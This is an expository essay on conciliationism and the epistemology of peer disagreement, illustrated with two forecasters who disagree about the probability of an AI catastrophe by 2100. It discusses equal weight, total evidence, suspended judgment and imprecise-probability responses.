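# Conciliationism and forecasting: must forecasters who disagree suspend judgment, and does the advice undermine itself?

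## What is conciliationism, and who is an epistemic peer?

Conciliationism is a family of views in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. They hold that when you learn that someone as well placed as you to judge a question disagrees with you, you should move toward that person's opinion or lose confidence in your own. Bryan Frances and Jonathan Matheson note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) that philosophers began to work on the subject rigorously, as a group, only in the 21st century. Their examples tend to come from arithmetic, horse races and religion, but the idea applies just as directly to people who forecast in probabilities. It raises the questions of whether forecasters who disagree must suspend judgment and whether the advice undermines itself.

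Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, have read the same papers, heard the same arguments, and agreed on what would count as an AI-caused catastrophe. Ana puts the chance of one by 2100 at 20%, and Ben puts it at 1%. When they compare estimates, they discover a disagreement that doesn't come from private information or different definitions.

Those numbers are credences, which are degrees of belief stated as probabilities between 0 and 1. Ana's is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.01. Philosophers often use a coarser scheme with three attitudes: believing a claim, disbelieving it, and suspending judgment, which means having considered the claim and neither believing nor disbelieving it. This scheme fits forecasters badly, because Ana and Ben both think a catastrophe unlikely and so might not count as disagreeing. Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, illustrates the problem with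 an atheist and an agnostic. On the three-way scheme they can't meet halfway, because no attitude lies halfway between disbelief and suspended judgment. But if the atheist's credence that God exists is 0.1 and the agnostic's is 0.5, they can meet at 0.3. Frances and Matheson count any difference in confidence as a disagreement, though they grant that this stretches the word a little.

### The restaurant bill

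The standard example comes from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends finish dinner. They can all see the total, and they agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. Two of them do the sum in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each person owes $43, the other that each owes $45. The two have a long history of dividing bills this way and usually get the same answer. When they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is especially tired tonight or has had noticeably more wine than the other, and both felt as sure as usual while doing the sum.

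Christensen thinks it is clear that the diner who got $43 should become less confident in that answer and more confident in $45. He adds, a little more tentatively, that she should end up giving the two answers roughly equal credence. At least one of them has made a mistake. Her friend was right as often as she was in past disputes, and nothing about this evening gives her reason to think the mistake was her friend's. Her own sum still looks right to her, but it would also look right if she had made a mistake without noticing. Christensen later observed in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that most philosophers who reject conciliationism as a general view accept this verdict too.

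The diners compromise on how confident they are in each answer, not on the dollar amount. Neither should conclude that the share is $44, an answer that nobody reached and both may have good reason to rule out.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga (2007) discusses another of Christensen's examples, in which you and a friend each calculate your share of a modest dinner bill, and you get $28 while she gets $280. Elga thinks you may keep trusting your own answer, and he explains why without appealing to the arithmetic itself. If someone had asked you beforehand who would be right if you disagreed and her answer struck you as insane, you would have bet on yourself. But suppose your friend finds your answer equally insane, and in past disagreements of this kind each of you has turned out to be wrong about half the time. Then you should consider each of you equally likely to be right. Similarly,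 Ben may find a forecast of 20% absurd, but that gives him little reason to favor his own 1% if Ana finds 1% just as absurd.

In another of Christensen's examples, two meteorologists trained together and study the same data with the same models. One arrives at a 55% chance of rain tomorrow and the other at 45%. Their Brier scores over many past predictions are equally good. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better.) Christensen holds that each should revise here too, even though the data do not settle the answer the way a bill total does. Ana and Ben are in much the same position, except that nobody has a record of checked forecasts about AI catastrophes to compare them by.

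Disagreement of this kind is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well you have judged your evidence rather than about the question itself. A report on how a new AI system behaves would be ordinary evidence for Ana. But Ben read what she read, so his estimate of 1% mainly gives her a reason to wonder whether she judged it well.

People outside philosophy are less willing to lower their confidence when others disagree. Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, surveyed 3,367 climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists, students and university alumni. In one of two questionnaires, they asked whether finding that equally well-informed people hold significantly different opinions on the science sometimes makes the respondent less confident. On a scale from 1 to 7 with a midpoint of 4, the astrophysicists averaged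 4.5, while every other group averaged below the midpoint, from 3.6 for climate scientists down to 2.9 for alumni. I would not take this as support for standing firm. The climate scientists also tended to suspect that an expert who rejects the dominant view is not really well informed (5.0 on the same scale), so many of them may have been picturing someone they did not regard as an equal. The question was also about how respondents react to disagreement, not how they ought to react, which is what conciliationism addresses.

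### Two accounts of peerhood

Someone "as well placed as you are" is called an epistemic peer, meaning someone you had reason, before the dispute, to think as likely as you to be right about the question. Philosophers make this definition more precise in two ways.

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, counts two people as epistemic peers about a question if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. He took the term from Gary Gutting, who in 1982 had applied it to the virtues alone. Kelly notes that how close two people must be to count as equal varies, as it does when we call two people the same height. By a strict enough standard, no two people are peers about anything. He also treats peerhood as relative to a subject, since someone can be fair-minded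 about other people's work and very biased about her own.

Elga defines peers by results instead. You count a friend as a peer if you think that, if the two of you were to disagree, you would be equally likely to be mistaken. Suppose Ana knows more about machine learning and Ben knows more about how often predictions of disaster have come true. They are not peers on a strict reading of Kelly's definition, since their knowledge differs, but they can be on Elga's if their advantages cancel out. Frances and Matheson make the same point about a longer list of factors, including background knowledge, time spent and distractions. People who match on every factor will be equally likely to judge correctly, but people who differ on some factors can be too.

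The condition "supposing the two of you come to disagree" matters in Elga's definition. Frances and Matheson describe a person who is very confident that global warming is happening and who thinks that an acquaintance, Taylor, is just as likely to judge the matter correctly. If Taylor turned out to deny global warming, though, that person would put their own chance of being the one who is right at over 95%. So they consider Taylor a peer in the sense of being equally likely to judge correctly, but not in the sense of being equally likely to be right if the two disagree. Ana could similarly say that Ben is a sound judge in general, but that if he ever gave a forecast below 5% she would know he had gone wrong. Elga, however, asks for the judgment she would make with her own reasoning about the disputed question set aside, and she may then have no reason to expect the error to be Ben's.

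A calculator can show that $43 is the right answer for the restaurant bill, but whether or not AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, the outcome won't show that Ana's 20% or Ben's 1% was right. If there is no catastrophe, Ana's squared error is 0.04 and Ben's is 0.0001; if there is one, hers is 0.64 and his is about 0.98 (lower is better; own arithmetic). A single result therefore tells us little about who judged the evidence better. For forecasters, "equally likely to be right" has to mean something like "equally accurate in the long run, as far as anyone could tell beforehand". Where a track record exists, as with the meteorologists, it can support that judgment directly. Where none exists, the obvious alternative is to use Kelly's conditions and ask whether Ben has read as much as Ana and is as careful and as free of bias.

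Exact peers hardly exist, and Feldman and Warfield (2010) present the notion as an idealisation in *Disagreement*. This may matter less than it seems. Frances and Matheson compare peerhood with body weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you cannot tell which of them is heavier, it is sensible to act much as if they weighed the same. Similarly, Ana can treat Ben as a peer if she has no good reason to think either of them is better placed, even without proof that they are exactly equal. Whether real AI forecasters are peers in this sense is a separate and harder question.

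### The equal weight view and its rivals

The strong form of conciliationism is the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts as much as your own. Elga holds that once you learn of a disagreement, your confidence that you are right should equal the confidence you would have had if, before thinking the question through, you had supposed that you would disagree in these circumstances. With a peer, that confidence is 50%. The view has four parts, and different critics attack different ones.

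- Accuracy-peerhood: two people are peers about a claim when they are equally well placed to have accurate beliefs about it. Ana and Ben can be peers in this sense even if both have reasoned acceptably, because 20% and 1% cannot both be the most accurate forecast that their evidence allows.
- Independence: your reasons for discounting a peer's opinion must not rest on the reasoning in dispute. Ana may discount Ben's number because he skimmed the papers, but not because her own analysis shows 1% to be too low.
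- Equal weight: you should treat the two opinions as equally credible. Ana should think it no more likely that she has judged the evidence well than that Ben has.
- First-order import: what you conclude about your reliability must carry over to your belief about the question. Having granted that her 20% has no better claim than Ben's 1%, Ana cannot simply go on believing 20%.

None of this yet determines what probability Ana should end up with. Many writers describe the equal weight view as "splitting the difference", which would put her at the midpoint, 10.5% (own arithmetic), but Elga denies that the view generally amounts to averaging. Christensen's later paper gives a counterexample in which you are 92% confident of something, having lowered your confidence a little to allow for possible error, and then learn that a peer has independently reached 91%. It would be odd to drop toward 91%,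 because the near-agreement suggests that you did not make the error you were allowing for, so your confidence should if anything go up.

Richard Feldman, Christensen, Elga and Matheson have defended the equal weight view or something close to it. Feldman uses the coarse three-way division into belief, disbelief and suspended judgment, and concludes that when two equally careful people have reviewed the same information and reached contrary conclusions, both should suspend judgment.

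The steadfast view, which opposes conciliationism, holds that you may at least sometimes keep your opinion unchanged after learning that a peer disagrees. Feldman and Warfield report that none of the contributors to their volume claims that you can always safely ignore a peer. Kelly argues in his 2006 paper that if you have scrutinised the evidence thoroughly, a peer's dissent does not by itself make it unreasonable to keep your belief. Whether you may keep it depends on whether you read the evidence correctly. If the evidence supports 20%, Ana may keep her forecast and Ben should change his. Kelly partly retreats from this position in his later paper, where he defends the Total Evidence View, on which the original evidence and the opinions of peers both help to determine what you should believe. Michael Titelbaum, Brian Weatherson and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio also resist conciliationism, chiefly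 because they doubt that evidence about your own reliability should affect your other beliefs as much as conciliationists suppose.

According to Christensen, conciliationists think you may not use your own reasoning about a question when you assess someone who disagrees with you about it, and this divides them from the other camp.

These philosophers are about as good a set of peers as one could find, and they disagree about conciliationism. A conciliationist who follows the view therefore seems bound to lose confidence in it, which is the self-undermining objection. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen said that he is significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, and admitted that he suspects he is still a bit more confident than the view allows.

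## Why should another forecaster's opinion change yours when you both have the same evidence?

Ben has read nothing that Ana has not read, so his forecast of 1% gives her no new evidence about AI. The argument that she should still change her forecast rests on a symmetry between them. Forecasts of 20% and 1% cannot both be the most accurate that the shared evidence allows, so at least one forecaster has misjudged it. Before they disagreed, Ana had reason to think Ben was as likely as she was to judge the evidence well, and she can find nothing outside the dispute to suggest that the mistake is his. If she accepts that it is just as likely to be hers, she has a reason to be less confident in her forecast of 20%. Cohen (2013), in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, thinks this symmetry means that the equal weight view, or something close to it, must be correct.

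Ana might try to break the symmetry by giving her forecast extra weight because it is hers, or because it is in fact correct. Conciliationists have a different reply to each reason.

### A hundred disputes

Elga uses a bootstrapping argument against people who favor an opinion simply because it is their own. Suppose Ana and Ben answer a long series of yes-or-no questions about AI from the same evidence. They give opposite answers to 100 of them, so exactly one of them is right each time, and nobody yet knows the correct answer to any of the questions. Suppose also that Ana is entitled to be 70% confident in each dispute that she is right.

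She should then expect to be right in about 70 of the 100. If she treats the disputes as independent, the probability that she is right in more than half is about 99.998%, and it would still be 97% if she were only 60% confident in each (own arithmetic). So, without checking any outcomes, she may become practically certain that her record is better than Ben's and conclude that she is the better forecaster.

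Elga considers this absurd, and he seems right. Ana has only compared her answers with Ben's and assumed that he made most of the mistakes. Ben can go through the same 100 disputes, assume the same 70% in his own favor, and become just as certain that he is better. Even if Ana did judge most of the questions better, comparing the two lists gives her no evidence of it. The same argument works against giving Ben extra weight, which leaves 50% for each of them.

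Kelly agrees that the argument defeats the extra weight view but denies that it applies to his own. He would not allow Ana a policy of being 70% confident in every dispute. How confident she may be depends on how well the evidence supports her answer to the particular question, and sometimes she should suspect that she is the one who erred. But if she has in fact read the evidence better in most of the disputes, and her confidence comes from reading it well, he sees nothing absurd in her concluding that Ben is not her peer after all. Similarly, if someone seems sensible at the first meeting of a seminar but defends his views badly all semester, the other members can reasonably lower their opinion of him.

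Conciliationists can accept some of this. Christensen imagines that 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, while the other 1% are right only 1% of the time. You are extremely sure that your almanac is good, and you compare it with a stranger's. If the two differ on one entry, your confidence in your almanac's entry should fall from 98% to about 60%, assuming the entries are true-or-false claims and the errors are independent (own arithmetic). But if they differ on 17 entries in a row, you should conclude that the stranger's almanac is bad and trust yours again, even on the first entry. This doesn't conflict with Elga's argument, because you had a reason to favor your almanac before you compared them. Ana may likewise be more certain that she isn't wildly unreliable than that Ben isn't. That could matter if he disagreed with her about everything, but it matters much less in a single dispute.

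### Elga's rule

The 50% is a special case of Elga's general rule, which also covers cases in which you have a reason to favor one side. The rule uses your prior conditional probability of being right, which is how confident you were beforehand that you would be right if the two of you disagreed in the circumstances you have since learned about. Once you do disagree, you should be exactly that confident in your own answer. For example, suppose you know that your friend, unlike you, can't think straight in hot weather, and you were 80% confident that she would be the mistaken one if the two of you disagreed on a hot day. When you do disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is mistaken. If you had expected her to be the better judge, you should favor her answer under the same rule.

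Elga uses "prior" to describe what Ana thinks once she sets aside her reasoning about the disputed question and what she knows of Ben's, much as you can ask what you think of a celebrity setting aside what you read in the tabloids. He doesn't mean earlier in time. Ana may have formed her views on AI risk years before she met Ben, so there may never have been a time when she had an opinion of him but none about the question. The circumstances also have to leave out the detailed steps of her argument. Otherwise she would have to think through the disputed question again to apply the rule, and the rule would amount to the ordinary advice to take all your information into account.

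In a footnote, Elga gives a version for degrees of belief, which suits forecasters better. Ana should set aside her own reasoning and adopt the probability she would have given a catastrophe on the supposition that she would arrive at 20% and Ben at 1%. If, for illustration, she would have expected such events to happen about 6% of the time when their forecasts come out that way, she should move to 6% rather than to 10.5%, the midpoint of their forecasts. This prior judgment is hard for Ana to make because she has no past AI catastrophes to base it on.

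### The independence principle

Elga's rule and the symmetry argument both depend on the independence principle. In Christensen's version, Ana may not use the reasoning behind her initial belief to decide how much weight to give Ben's. Otherwise she could argue that 20% is right, so Ben must be wrong, and anyone could dismiss any number of experts the same way, however reliable they were.

She may still use facts about how each of them reasoned, for example that Ben wrote his forecast at three in the morning, because she can know those facts without assuming that 20% is right.

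The principle does not specify how far Ana should move once she has made her assessment. Christensen compares two ways to complete it. The first requires her to move toward Ben unless she has an independent reason to think that she is better informed or more likely to have reasoned well. The second requires her to move only to the extent that she has independent reason to think Ben her equal. Suppose a man in a foil hat tells you that nearly everyone is deluded. He disputes so many of your beliefs that you have almost nothing left with which to assess him independently. Under the first version, you would have to give up most of what you believe, because you could not show that you were better placed. Under the second, you can largely ignore him, because you lack good reason to consider him your equal, which is why Christensen prefers it. Ana should therefore give Ben's forecast more weight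 the better her grounds are for considering him a peer.

### When a peer says something absurd

The independence principle seems to give the wrong answer when a peer's opinion is implausible enough. Kelly considers a version of the restaurant case in which you calculate that each person owes $43 and your friend says $450, which is more than the whole bill. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, illustrates another of Kelly's objections with two magazine editors. Rory mentions the 14th-century plague to Max, whom she considers her peer on common historical knowledge, and Max says he doesn't believe it happened. He seems sober and alert. Rory surely shouldn't start to doubt that the Black Death occurred. The obvious reason is that she has overwhelming evidence that it did, but the independence principle seems to bar her from using that evidence to discount Max's opinion.

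Christensen answers that people in such cases have other grounds for standing firm. Suppose a diner works out her share on paper and with a calculator, checks it several times, and gets $43 each time. Her friend seems to have done the same but reports $45. Two people who take this much care almost never sincerely report different answers, so something strange must have happened. One of them may be joking, lying, drunk, or only going through the motions. The diner can rule out most of these explanations for herself but not for her friend. Christensen calls this knowledge "personal information", a term he takes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. The diner could have reasoned this way before she saw the bill, so she is not relying on her own arithmetic.

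An invented example shows why this helps only in extreme cases. Suppose each diner makes an unnoticed slip in one out of 20 mental sums, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the friend is joking or badly confused. If they disagree, the diner should be only about 50.5% confident that she is right, because an ordinary slip is by far the most likely explanation and either of them could have made it. If careful checking reduces each diner's chance of a slip to one in a million, she should be 99.9% confident. I calculated these figures by assuming that she can fully rule out the strange explanations for herself and that only one of them is wrong.

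Kelly thinks there is a simpler explanation. You know that the whole bill is less than $450, so giving that answer any significant credence would be unreasonable, even when a peer announces it. *From Independence to Conciliationism* (Lord 2014) presses a related point, as Justin reports. Christensen has shown that Rory can dismiss Max without breaking the independence principle, but the principle still forbids her to dismiss him because of her evidence for the plague, which seems an equally legitimate reason. This objection has some force. If Rory could somehow establish that Max was sincere, sober and well, she would lose most of Christensen's explanations, but she probably still should not take seriously the idea that the plague never happened. Christensen could reply that nobody can ever rule out all of these things about another person.

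Justin proposes a narrower principle, that you have to set aside only the reasoning the disagreement calls into question. Rory and Max are peers about common historical knowledge, so she may not use that knowledge against him. But Rory has also read a magazine article about the plague that goes beyond common knowledge, and she may use what she learned from it. Justin leaves open whether something she vividly remembers from school would count as common knowledge. His proposal seems to make too much depend on the article. Someone who knew about the plague only from school would be just as entitled to dismiss Max, and would still need Christensen's explanation.

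Other philosophers have found further problems with the wording. In *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement*, Moon (2016) gives a series of counterexamples. In one that Justin retells, a reliable source tells you that David is at a party and that Peter is unreliable about where David is. When Peter says that David stayed home, you can reasonably dismiss him, even though your reason comes from the same testimony as your belief about David. In *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, Brauer points out that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean a single episode of thinking or a type of argument. If it means a single episode, Ana could perhaps go through the papers again and use her second reading against Ben. Christensen concedes in *Formulating Independence* (2020) that existing versions of the principle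 tend to be vague or ambiguous.

None of these exceptions helps Ana much. She has no nearly infallible method for forecasting catastrophes, and Ben has all the evidence she has. To keep her forecast near 20% because her analysis supports it, she has to reject the independence principle altogether.

### Does it matter who judged the evidence correctly?

Kelly (2006) first defended what Elga calls the right-reasons view. On this view, Ana may keep her 20% forecast if the evidence supports it, because Ben's mistake is no reason for her to make one too.

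Kelly later decided that this goes too far. He imagines a mathematician who, working alone, proves a famous conjecture and becomes practically certain that it is true. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, and each independently judges it unsound. The proof is in fact sound, but she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain when the whole mathematical community disagrees with her. If all of their opinions together should lower her confidence, then the first one should already have lowered it a little, even though her proof is sound. Otherwise she could hear every opinion in turn and remain as certain as she was at the start.

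Kelly's total evidence view therefore counts both the original evidence and the peers' judgments about it. To compare it with the equal weight view, he imagines two peers with credences of 0.2 and 0.8, whose shared evidence supports 0.2. If both move to 0.5, as the equal weight view seems to require, the original evidence no longer affects the result. Kelly gives several arguments that this is wrong.

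- If the evidence supports 0.3 and two peers misread it as supporting 0.7 and 0.9, they could meet at 0.8 and count as reasonable, although both had done a poor job.
- If opinions outweigh the evidence when there are two people, it is hard to see why they shouldn't when there is only one. Someone who had misread the evidence and arrived at 0.7 would then be reasonable in believing 0.7 simply because she believed it.
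- Another person's belief is evidence for the same reason that red litmus paper is evidence of an acid: it is a reliable sign of how things are. There seems to be no reason to let signs of one kind count for everything and signs of another kind for nothing.

On Kelly's total evidence view, if the evidence supports 20%, Ana and Ben should both end up between 10.5%, the midpoint of their forecasts, and 20%, so Ben has further to move. If it supports 1%, both should end up between 1% and 10.5%, so Ana has further to move. As more peers form opinions independently, those opinions count for more, until Kelly's view and the equal weight view give nearly the same advice.

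Christensen replies that conciliationism only describes how to respond to one piece of evidence, the disagreement. The peer who moves from 0.8 to 0.5 has responded properly to the disagreement, but his belief is not fully rational because he misread the original evidence. The peer who moves from 0.2 to 0.5 read that evidence correctly and then took account of a misleading opinion, which is not irrational.

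Kelly finds it odd that two people with the same evidence and the same credence could differ in this way. Christensen explains it with a drug trial. Suppose there is a 50% chance that he has taken a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. He should doubt his answer to an algebra problem, but someone else working on it has no reason to worry about his pill. Similarly, Ana can check her reasoning against Ben's opinion but not against her own. A third forecaster who read the same evidence and then met them both would have one opinion on each side, and could stay closer to what the evidence supports. Christensen thinks Kelly's verdict is right for this third person but wrong for Ana.

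Another, more practical objection to letting the correct party move less is that Ana may not be able to tell whether she is that party. Misreading the evidence can feel just like reading it well, and Ben is as convinced by his analysis as she is by hers. If each assumes they judged correctly and moves only a quarter of the way toward the other, Ana will end up at 15.25% and Ben at 5.75% (own arithmetic), even though at most one of them was entitled to move less.

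Kelly grants that the two situations can seem the same from the inside, but denies that this makes them equally reasonable. A drunk person should trust his decisions less than usual, yet some of them are still more sensible than others. This seems right as an account of which forecaster has reasoned better, but it is much less useful to Ana, who is trying to find out whether she is that forecaster. Conciliationists face a milder version of the same problem. Ana can also be wrong about whether Ben is her peer without noticing, but she can at least look for evidence about that outside the dispute.

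### Can two different forecasts both be reasonable?

We have assumed so far that when people disagree on the same evidence, someone has made a mistake. Kelly questions this. Suppose you are 70% confident of something and a peer is slightly less confident. Each of you thinks, and already thought before you met, that the other's credence is perfectly reasonable on the evidence. It is hard to see why either of you should change your credence. Kelly thinks that defenders of the equal weight view should deny that this case is possible, which requires the uniqueness thesis. This thesis holds that for any body of evidence and any claim, exactly one level of confidence in the claim is rational.

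Uniqueness is a very strong thesis. Bayesians model learning as updating a prior, which is a set of probabilities held before the evidence comes in. In their terms, uniqueness means that only one prior is fully rational and that even a slight departure from it is a failure of rationality. Kelly notes that even Bayesians who want strict limits on priors usually reject this claim.

Justin argues that conciliationists don't need uniqueness, the claim that a body of evidence makes only one credence rational. If peers are people who are equally well placed to have accurate beliefs, conciliationists need only the weaker claim that at most one credence is the most accurate the evidence allows. Two people can both be rational without being equally accurate. Elga likewise notes that his rule for degrees of belief doesn't depend on uniqueness. The weaker claim is fairly clear for weather forecasts,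 because rain follows a particular share of days with data like today's. It is less clear what the most accurate available forecast would be for an event with no close precedents.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that their evidence is twice as likely to arise in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not. Ana's prior was about 11.1%, or odds of 1 to 8. Doubling the odds gives 1 to 4, which is 20%. Ben's prior was about 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 198, and doubling those gives 1 to 99, which is 1% (own arithmetic). Neither made a mistake in updating, and if any coherent prior is permissible, neither was irrational.

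Ana still has a reason to consider changing her forecast. If it was permissible for her to start at 11.1%, it was also permissible for Ben to start at 0.5%, so she can't prefer her own prior just because it was allowed. She needs a reason, independent of the prior itself, to expect forecasts that start from hers to be more accurate. A Bayesian who accepts any coherent prior may reply that there is no neutral position from which to compare the two. Ana's prior includes her views about which risks are plausible and whose judgment to trust, and if she sets those aside, she may have little left with which to assess Ben. On Christensen's preferred version of the principle, she would then have less reason to change her forecast. She would have more reason if she had outside evidence, for example that people who start from low probabilities for unprecedented events had done as well as she has on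 questions that have been settled.

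## Does conciliationism tell a forecaster to suspend judgment?

Under conciliationism, forecasters who disagree should suspend judgment if the only attitudes available are belief, disbelief and suspended judgment. If their opinions are credences, they should instead move to a new probability, which is rarely 50%.

Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, condenses Feldman's three-attitude version into the rule that peers who recognize that they disagree about a claim should suspend belief about it. Dixon uses this version partly because it avoids the technicalities of degrees of belief. Forecasters can't avoid them, because Ana's 20% and Ben's 1% differ only in degree. Someone has to translate those numbers into the three attitudes before the rule can apply to Ana and Ben.

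### From credences to beliefs

The usual way to translate credences into beliefs uses a threshold. Suppose you believe a claim when your credence in it is at least 90%, disbelieve it when your credence is 10% or less, and suspend judgment in between. Philosophers call this kind of rule Lockean, after John Locke. The choice of 90% is arbitrary, and other thresholds would work the same way.

A forecaster might give a 40% chance to the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, will arrive before 2035. By the 90% threshold, she neither believes nor disbelieves the claim, so she suspends judgment. But she has still made a forecast, which other people can plan around, bet against, and score when 2035 comes.

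With the same threshold, Ben disbelieves that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, while Ana suspends judgment. Under Feldman's rule, Ben should also suspend judgment and Ana should continue to do so. If they instead moved to the midpoint of their credences, 10.5%, they would both be just inside the range for suspension, so the two versions would give the same result.

That agreement depends on the threshold. At 85%, Ana still starts out suspending judgment and Ben disbelieving, but a credence of 10.5% now counts as disbelief for both. Learning that a peer disagrees would then move Ana from suspension to disbelief, because Ben's forecast gives her a reason to think a catastrophe less likely than she had thought. At 75%, both disbelieve from the start, so the three-attitude version has no disagreement to settle, even though one forecast is 20 times the other (own arithmetic).

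### Why 50% is not neutral

Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, show what is wrong with translating "suspend judgment" as "adopt a credence of 50%", as people who think in credences often do. Suppose you are 80% confident that it will rain in Riga tomorrow and a peer is 90% confident. It would be foolish for you both to move to 50%, because you both think rain is much more likely than not, and your disagreement gives neither of you a reason to abandon that shared view. Elkin and Wheeler propose a Reasonable Range Principle, under which the peers' new credence should be no lower than the lowest credence among them and no higher than the highest.

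Ana and Ben also agree that a catastrophe is less likely than not. Moving to 50% would raise Ana's forecast by 30 percentage points and Ben's by 49, to an opinion that neither of them holds. Both would expect 50% to be less accurate than their own forecast. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens, while Ana expects 0.16 from her 20% and Ben expects about 0.01 from his 1% (own arithmetic).

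Giving 50% to every disputed claim can also break the laws of probability. Suppose forecasters dispute whether AGI will arrive before 2035, between 2035 and 2049, or not before 2050. Exactly one of these must be true, but if each gets 50%, the total is 150%.

Christensen would reject the Reasonable Range Principle as a general rule, because he thinks near-agreement with a peer can make you more confident than either of you was before. Elkin and Wheeler consider this absurd unless you think your peer is biased. Their principle seems too strict here, at least when peers tend to make mistakes independently. But this exception doesn't support moving to 50%, because a shared opinion could only justify leaving the range by making the peers more confident of what they already agree on.

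The midpoint of two credences is 50% only when one is as far above 50% as the other is below it. In an example from Weber's *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition* (2021), Richard is 25% confident that Pete will drink more than three beers tonight, Siena is 75% confident, and they are equally good at predicting this. Splitting the difference puts both at 50%. If Ben's forecast of a catastrophe were 80% instead of 1%, he and Ana would also meet at 50%, and the other common rules for combining forecasts would give the same answer.

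### Is suspended judgment a kind of credence?

Under the threshold rule, suspending judgment is just having a middling credence. The philosopher Jane Friedman argues that it is a separate attitude.

Part of Friedman's case in *Suspended Judgment* (2013) is that suspending judgment takes more than lacking a belief. She observes that cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they hadn't suspended judgment about it. Lacking a belief after thinking about the question isn't enough either. Friedman imagines two readers who wonder whether her mother was a juror in a bank robbery trial in 1970. One realizes that he has no idea and suspends judgment. The other starts to think about it, is interrupted by a phone call, and forgets the question. Neither has a belief about the trial, but only the first has suspended judgment. Friedman concludes that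 the first reader must have some attitude that represents his indecision.

She allows that someone in this state may still favor one side, so Ana could think a catastrophe unlikely and still be undecided about whether one will happen. In a later paper, *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, Friedman (2024) compares suspension to curiosity. We believe that something is so, but we suspend judgment about whether it is so, or about when or why. On this account, suspension is directed at a question rather than a claim.

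*Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio 2022) sets out Friedman's argument against identifying suspension with a middling credence. When you have no evidence about a claim, you may suspend judgment about it. Suppose you have no evidence about any of ten unrelated claims, and your credence in each is 50%. According to Friedman, you also have no evidence about whether all ten are true or whether at least one is, so you may suspend judgment about those claims too. But if you treat the ten as independent, your credence should be about 0.1% that all are true and 99.9% that at least one is (own arithmetic). With more claims, these figures come as close to 0 and 100% as you like. So if suspension is a range of credences, the range must include every credence between 0 and 100%, excluding only those two endpoints.

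That leaves only a credence of 100% for belief, which del Rio thinks is too strict. Suppose you hold one ticket in a fair raffle with a million tickets and one prize. He thinks you may believe that your ticket will lose, even though your credence should be 99.9999%, which on this view counts as suspension. Standard Bayesian updating also never lowers a credence of 100%, so nobody who followed it could give up a belief after learning something new.

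One step in Friedman's argument is questionable. Someone who gives each of ten independent claims a 50% chance seems to have a good reason to believe that at least one is true, even with no evidence about any of them in particular. A defender of the threshold could say that suspending judgment about whether at least one is true is a mistake. But Rosa, in *Rational requirements for suspended judgment*, also finds strong objections to the threshold account, as well as to an alternative based on the logic of belief, though he identifies a core of requirements that the two accounts share.

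If Friedman is right, whether to suspend judgment is a separate question from which credence to have. Ana could settle on 10.5% and remain undecided about whether a catastrophe will happen. A conciliationist who told her only to suspend judgment would not have told her what to forecast.

### A range instead of a number

The best case for real suspension of judgment among forecasters comes from imprecise probabilities, which represent an opinion by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Elkin and Wheeler propose this as the response to peer disagreement. Averaging treats a peer's opinion as information that improves your forecast, but they think a disagreement should sometimes leave you more uncertain. The average of Ben's 1% and Ana's 20% is 10.5%, which is as exact as the two forecasts. Elkin and Wheeler would replace it with a set whose lowest member is 1% and highest is 20%. Stewart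 and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, likewise argue that a group's opinion need not be a single probability distribution.

They explain the two ends of the range with bets. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and ignore the problem of collecting the money. On her own, Ana would buy it for anything less than 20 cents and sell it for anything more. Ben would do the same at 1 cent. When Ana learns that Ben would not pay more than 1 cent, she has reason to worry that she would overpay, so her buying price should fall to his. When Ben learns that Ana would not sell for less than 20 cents, he has similar reason to raise his selling price to hers. Both then buy below 1 cent, sell above 20 cents, and may decline to trade in between.

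Elkin and Wheeler allow the set to contain the values between 1% and 20%, but they don't require it. Those values are the weighted averages of the two opinions, and Elkin and Wheeler think averaging can destroy a point of agreement. Suppose one meteorologist gives rain a 40% chance and a biased coin a 20% chance of landing heads, while a second gives rain 55% and heads 60%. Both consider the coin irrelevant to the weather. If they average their probabilities for every combination of outcomes, they will give rain a 51.25% chance after heads but 45% after tails (own arithmetic). They would then be willing to pay to see the coin land before forecasting the weather, which Elkin and Wheeler call absurd.

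It may not be absurd, because heads would be some evidence that the second meteorologist, who expected it more, is the better forecaster, and she also expects more rain. Elkin and Wheeler accept a similar inference in another case. Two people know that two urns have the same contents, either 99 red balls and one white or the reverse. One is sure that the balls are mostly red, and the other is sure that they are mostly white. At first, neither thinks a draw from one urn would help predict a draw from the other, but once they discover that they disagree, both should think it would. Once the meteorologists find that they disagree, they could likewise reconsider whether the coin is irrelevant, so the example is weaker evidence against averaging than it first appears.

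Weber makes a similar proposal, which he calls "spreading the difference", for a different reason. Disagreement shows that at least one peer misread the evidence, but it doesn't show that the midpoint is correct. Richard and Siena should therefore conclude that the right credence lies between 25% and 75%, without settling on any value in that range. Weber adds that the proposal also works for people who use only the three attitudes. With the 90% threshold, Ana and Ben would be undecided between suspending judgment and disbelieving.

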